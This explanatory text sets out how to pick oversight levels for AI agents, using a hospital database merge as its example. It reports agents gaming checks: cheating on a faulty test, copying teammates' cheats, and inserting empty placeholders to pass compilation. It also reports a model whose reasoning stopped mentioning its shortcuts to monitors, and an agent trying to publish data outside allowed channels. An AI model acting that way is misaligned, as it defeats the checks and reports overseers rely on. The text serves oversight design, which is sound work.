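The nuclear regulators advise sites to consider how their findings might lead them to move functions from AI back to people. The site should set the threshold for doing this before it starts, before anyone gets used to the new arrangement. For example, it could return gripping to an operator if supervisors miss three or more of ten staged failures. Supervisors who catch 90% of failures on average would fail that test about 7% of the time, and those who catch 60% would fail it about 83% of the time.

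## Choosing oversight levels for AI agents

A site can also set thresholds for handing work back to people when it uses an AI agent that works only in software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other programs or sending messages to other agents. Suppose a hospital's database holds 400,000 patient records, and 3,000 patients have two records each because different clinics registered them. A database administrator can merge the duplicates herself, or she can give the job to an agent and decide how closely to oversee it.

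### From robot modes to agents

In the closest equivalent to teleoperation, a database administrator asks an AI for help with wording commands but types each one herself. Nothing changes until she enters a command and, like a robot's operator, she knows what she meant it to do. It is closer to shared control if the AI completes the line as she types, or if software blocks a command that would empty a table.

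Under step approval, the agent chooses each command and the operator only accepts or rejects it. That makes her a supervisor, at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Step approval looks like hand control because she presses a key before every action, but a manager who counts it as hand control will overestimate how well she understands each action.

| Robot mode | Equivalent for a software agent | Who originates each action |
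|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Person types every command, with advice from an AI | Person |
| Shared control | AI completes the person's command, or software blocks a dangerous one | Both |
| Supervised autonomy with step approval | Agent proposes each command and waits for a yes | Agent |
| Supervised autonomy | Agent runs commands while a person watches and can stop it | Agent |
| Full autonomy | Agent runs commands with nobody watching who could stop it in time | Agent |

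### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by what the user does.

| Level | User's role | What it would mean for the merge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The administrator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can edit the agent's part or take it over at any time |
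| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for her advice; she can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks her only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval |
| 5 | Observer | She can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and traces scales of this kind back to Sheridan and Verplank's. Like theirs, the new scale doesn't record whether anyone is watching, so an agent stays at Level 5 when its observer leaves, even though it is then fully autonomous.

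Whether fully autonomous agents are already in operation depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that they are not yet, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes research agents at the self-driving company Nuro that work overnight and return finished code for engineers to review by morning. If nobody watches these agents at night, they are fully autonomous until the engineers arrive.

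Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is and what its tools let it do. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator could run all day without supervision and do little harm. A hospital can therefore reduce the risk to its records by watching the agent more closely or by giving it fewer permissions. Fewer permissions protect the records even when nobody is watching the agent.

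### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk to people grows as users cede more control. One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

Feng and colleagues partly agree. They think the risks of Level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody corrects them. An agent with a 1% chance of an uncorrected error at each step would complete 100 steps without one only about 37% of the time. They make exceptions for agents in closed environments, where their actions can't affect the outside world, and for work where human involvement would make the result worse, for example because the information is too complex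 for people to follow.

The closed environment is the stronger exception. An agent that practises the merge on an isolated copy of the database can't harm a patient, however badly it performs. It is harder to show that people make a result worse, because somebody has to be able to judge the result.

The missile example also supports a narrower conclusion than a ban. People caught the error because they could compare the alarm with independent evidence. An administrator who sees only the agent's proposed command and explanation has no such evidence, so her presence may add little protection.

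### How well people check an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

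Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Their rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate AI program that reviews each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Adding the person to the automated check would have helped very little, because people blocked only six commands that the check allowed. The check blocked 800 that people approved. Together they would have stopped 943 commands and let the other 110 through.

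The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a hospital's administrator would be. Anthropic, which sells the product, gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would catch every dangerous one. Even so, people who caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers would still have approved most of them. By comparison, the expected-loss calculation for the nuclear waste store justified supervised autonomy only if the supervisor caught at least 78% of unfamiliar situations.

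People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users may have preferred a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught, but it suggests that they read the plans. A plan to merge records can also reveal a bad matching rule that wouldn't be obvious from any single command.

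Many users don't keep step approval on. By mid-2026, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or let Claude Code run shell commands without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An organisation that relies on step approval should find out whether its staff have left it on.

In Anthropic's earlier data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

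Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to active monitoring. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). These interruptions show that someone was watching, but not that they would recognise a dangerous command.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used the automated check by default. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic also compared real sessions flagged by its safety systems, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and an AI model graded the sessions.

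Approval also takes time. Someone who spends 15 seconds on each of 200 daily requests loses 50 minutes a day. If she catches few errors, that time adds little oversight. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include changes to a hospital's live records. That review has to involve more than clicking through requests.

### When output outgrows review

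The same problem appears when people review finished work instead of individual commands. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set out to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and found that the company approached its goal in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

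Each reviewer then handled about twice as many changes. Automated review covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, as did later fixes. This is good evidence that quality did not collapse. But the same share of twice as many changes means about twice as many reversals, and engineers can only reverse mistakes someone has noticed. A wrongly merged patient record might go unnoticed until the patient's next visit.

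*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of changes from people who ran fleets of agents. The rate for those people was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole gap.

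Some projects need to move faster than a person directing each step could manage. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using about 64 agents at once to translate the 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, into Rust. The agents finished in 11 days and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. Reading the resulting million lines at one per second would take about 280 hours, which is longer than the 264 hours in those 11 days.

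Sumner supervised the process rather than each line of code. The agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial before translating the rest. At least two other agents checked each coding agent's changes for bugs without seeing its reasoning. Sumner monitored the results and, when something went wrong, changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

About two minutes into the full run, agents began disrupting each other's unsaved work, and Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, when the goal was to get the code to compile, agents substituted empty placeholders for functions that would not compile. A supervisor who watched only the falling error count would have thought the work was going well.

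An existing test suite with about a million checks made this degree of autonomy defensible. Before merging the new code, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running, and the merge did not yet release the code to ordinary users. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the agents, so this is a favourable account from an interested party.

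The case for autonomy here is still strong. Sumner estimates that the work cost about $165,000 and would have taken three engineers a year, which the team would never have spent on it. But few hospitals have close to a million automatic checks on whether two records belong to the same person.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

A robot arm has one gripper, and its motors have a top speed, so there is a limit to how much damage it can do in a second. Software can do far more. Suppose an agent merges 100 pairs of records per second, and the administrator takes 30 seconds to notice a problem and stop it. By then it has merged all 3,000. The stopping-time check still applies, but it counts records instead of millimetres:

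records changed before the stop = merges per second × response time in seconds

At one merge per second, she would stop the agent after 30 merges. Stopping it is also simpler than stopping a robot, because nothing falls when the agent pauses. A database can group changes into a transaction and save either all of them or none, so an interrupted merge need not leave a record half changed.

Actions are often easier to undo in software too. In a sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If only irreversible actions needed approval, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need it for about eight, few enough for a person to think about each one. But the estimate relies on an AI model's classifications, and many of the actions were small steps in writing code. Feng and colleagues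 also warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential.

A change that is easy to reverse can still have permanent effects. Suppose the agent merges the records of twin sisters, and a doctor gives one of them a dose based on the other's blood test. The administrator can separate the records in seconds, but the patient has already received the dose.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

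Robots with the same software can fail together, and agents that share a workspace can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and forbade them to write code just to satisfy that test. In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the team's shared record.

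Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing them in the record. One likely explanation is that other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. A site that blocks a bad action should also consider removing it from the material that other agents read.

Early warnings reduced cheating in one experiment. After seeing a single cheater's work, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 when an honest agent had posted a warning and two when there were two warnings. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

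Starting a new agent may also help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The results show that testing one agent alone may reveal little about how it will behave in a team. But we can't infer from them how often cheating would start or spread among agents that maintain a database, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

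### Agents that misreport their work

A robot's joint sensors record where the arm went, even if its software commanded a different movement. An agent's summary of its work comes from the same model that did the work, so it can repeat the model's mistakes or leave something out. Developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but training can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence.

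Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected a model's written reasoning during a small training run. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

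A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the rise in missed shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

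Customers also have few ways to judge how well a developer monitors its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers, who work at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, gave as their best guess that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

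The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions.

The review was about catastrophic harm, so it doesn't show that an agent is likely to misreport a database merge. But if limited capability is the main reason for reassurance, that reassurance weakens as models improve. The hospital should have its database record every command it receives, in a log that the agent can't edit, and should compare this log with the agent's own account.

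### Levels for the hospital database

The merge involves five kinds of action, and the right level of oversight differs between them.

| Action | Oversight | Reason | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read records | Full autonomy | Reading changes nothing, but nobody can undo a leak | Read-only account with no outside connection |
| Draft the merge | Full autonomy | A draft has no effect until someone runs it | No permission to run it on live records |
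| Test on a copy | Full autonomy | Mistakes stay on the copy | No connection from the copy to the live database or to patients |
| Change live records | A person approves the plan, then supervises each batch | A wrong merge can lead to wrong treatment | 50 merges per batch, with an automatic halt |
| Delete backups | A person does it, and a second person approves | The hospital may need the backups to undo other mistakes | No permission for the agent |

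For *reading*, the hospital should limit where the agent can send data. When an agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check blocked it. An agent with no outside connection can't make this mistake. If the AI model runs on a supplier's computers, the hospital can't remove every connection, so it should replace names and other identifying details before the agent reads the records.

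*Drafting* should produce a fixed program that the hospital can test on a copy of the database and then run unchanged, like the movement programs for TEPCO's robot arm at Fukushima. If the agent improvised commands on the live database, the tests on the copy would be little help in predicting the results.

Testing on a copy is only safe if the copy is isolated. A copied database might still be connected to the system that sends appointment reminders, and thousands of patients could receive a wrong date. The administrator should also add difficult cases to the copy, such as twins with the same surname, address and date of birth, without telling the agent which ones they are.

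*Changing live records* needs the administrator's attention most. Before she reads the agent's plan, she should write down what she expects, for instance that the merge will leave 397,000 records and that no patient's record will lose an allergy or a prescription. She can then compare the result with something she intended, which gives her back part of an operator's advantage.

Suppose 200 of the 3,000 pairs differ in some identifying detail. A person should decide each of these, which would take a little over three hours at one minute per pair. The remaining 2,800 make 56 batches. Spending two minutes on each batch, including checking five of its merges, would take the administrator just under two more hours. Approving all 3,000 merges one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take more than eight hours and probably be less effective, because her attention would fade.

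A reviewer who checks five merges in each batch of 50 will probably catch a repeated error within the first few batches but miss an isolated one. If one merge in ten were wrong, she would find at least one mistake in about 42% of batches. If a batch contained a single wrong merge, she would miss it nine times out of ten.

The safe stop should therefore check every merge, using a rule in the database that the agent can't change. If a merged record lacks an allergy or prescription that was in either original, or if a batch affects more than 50 pairs, the database should undo the whole batch and lock the agent's account. This rule would not catch the merge of the twins' records, because the merged record would contain everything from both originals. Another rule could block merges of records with different blood groups, but sisters may have the same one, so a person still has to decide the doubtful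 pairs.

The hospital can also gain time to find mistakes by starting with patients who have no appointment for at least a week. If it keeps the original records, the administrator may then have days to undo a wrong merge before a doctor relies on it. Some patients will arrive unexpectedly, so this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

*Deleting backups* should stay with people. Hospitals have to delete old backups, but they can do so on a fixed schedule that needs no judgement from an agent. An agent that runs out of storage during the merge might see old backups as the obvious thing to delete. It should be able to report the shortage, but its account should not have permission to delete them.

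### When to loosen or tighten the limits

The hospital could start by having people check all of the first 300 live merges. Even if they find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or up to 25 wrong merges among the remaining 2,500. A clean result may justify checking only a sample of the rest, but not letting the agent finish unwatched.

Larger batches become reasonable once more merges have passed a complete check, the safe stop has worked in a rehearsal, and the administrator has caught the wrong merges that a colleague planted. If she approves a plan with a planted error, the hospital should improve the review before enlarging the batches. She should also occasionally do merges by hand so that she can still finish the job if the agent fails.

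The hospital should stop the agent and return it to read-only access if, for example, the agent's report differs from the database's log in a way nobody can explain, or the agent tries to get around a blocked action. If the agent has taken a forbidden shortcut, the hospital should start a new agent without the old one's working record, because Vaid's results suggest that agents repeat what they have seen accepted.

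The original limits should also return whenever the model, tools or database change. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy an agent may use, which developers would have to renew after such a change. The hospital can apply the same rule without a certificate by repeating its tests on the copy and then checking the next 300 live merges in full.

Good results from the merges don't justify letting the agent delete backups. That might save the hospital a few minutes a month, but one wrong deletion could leave it unable to repair other mistakes.
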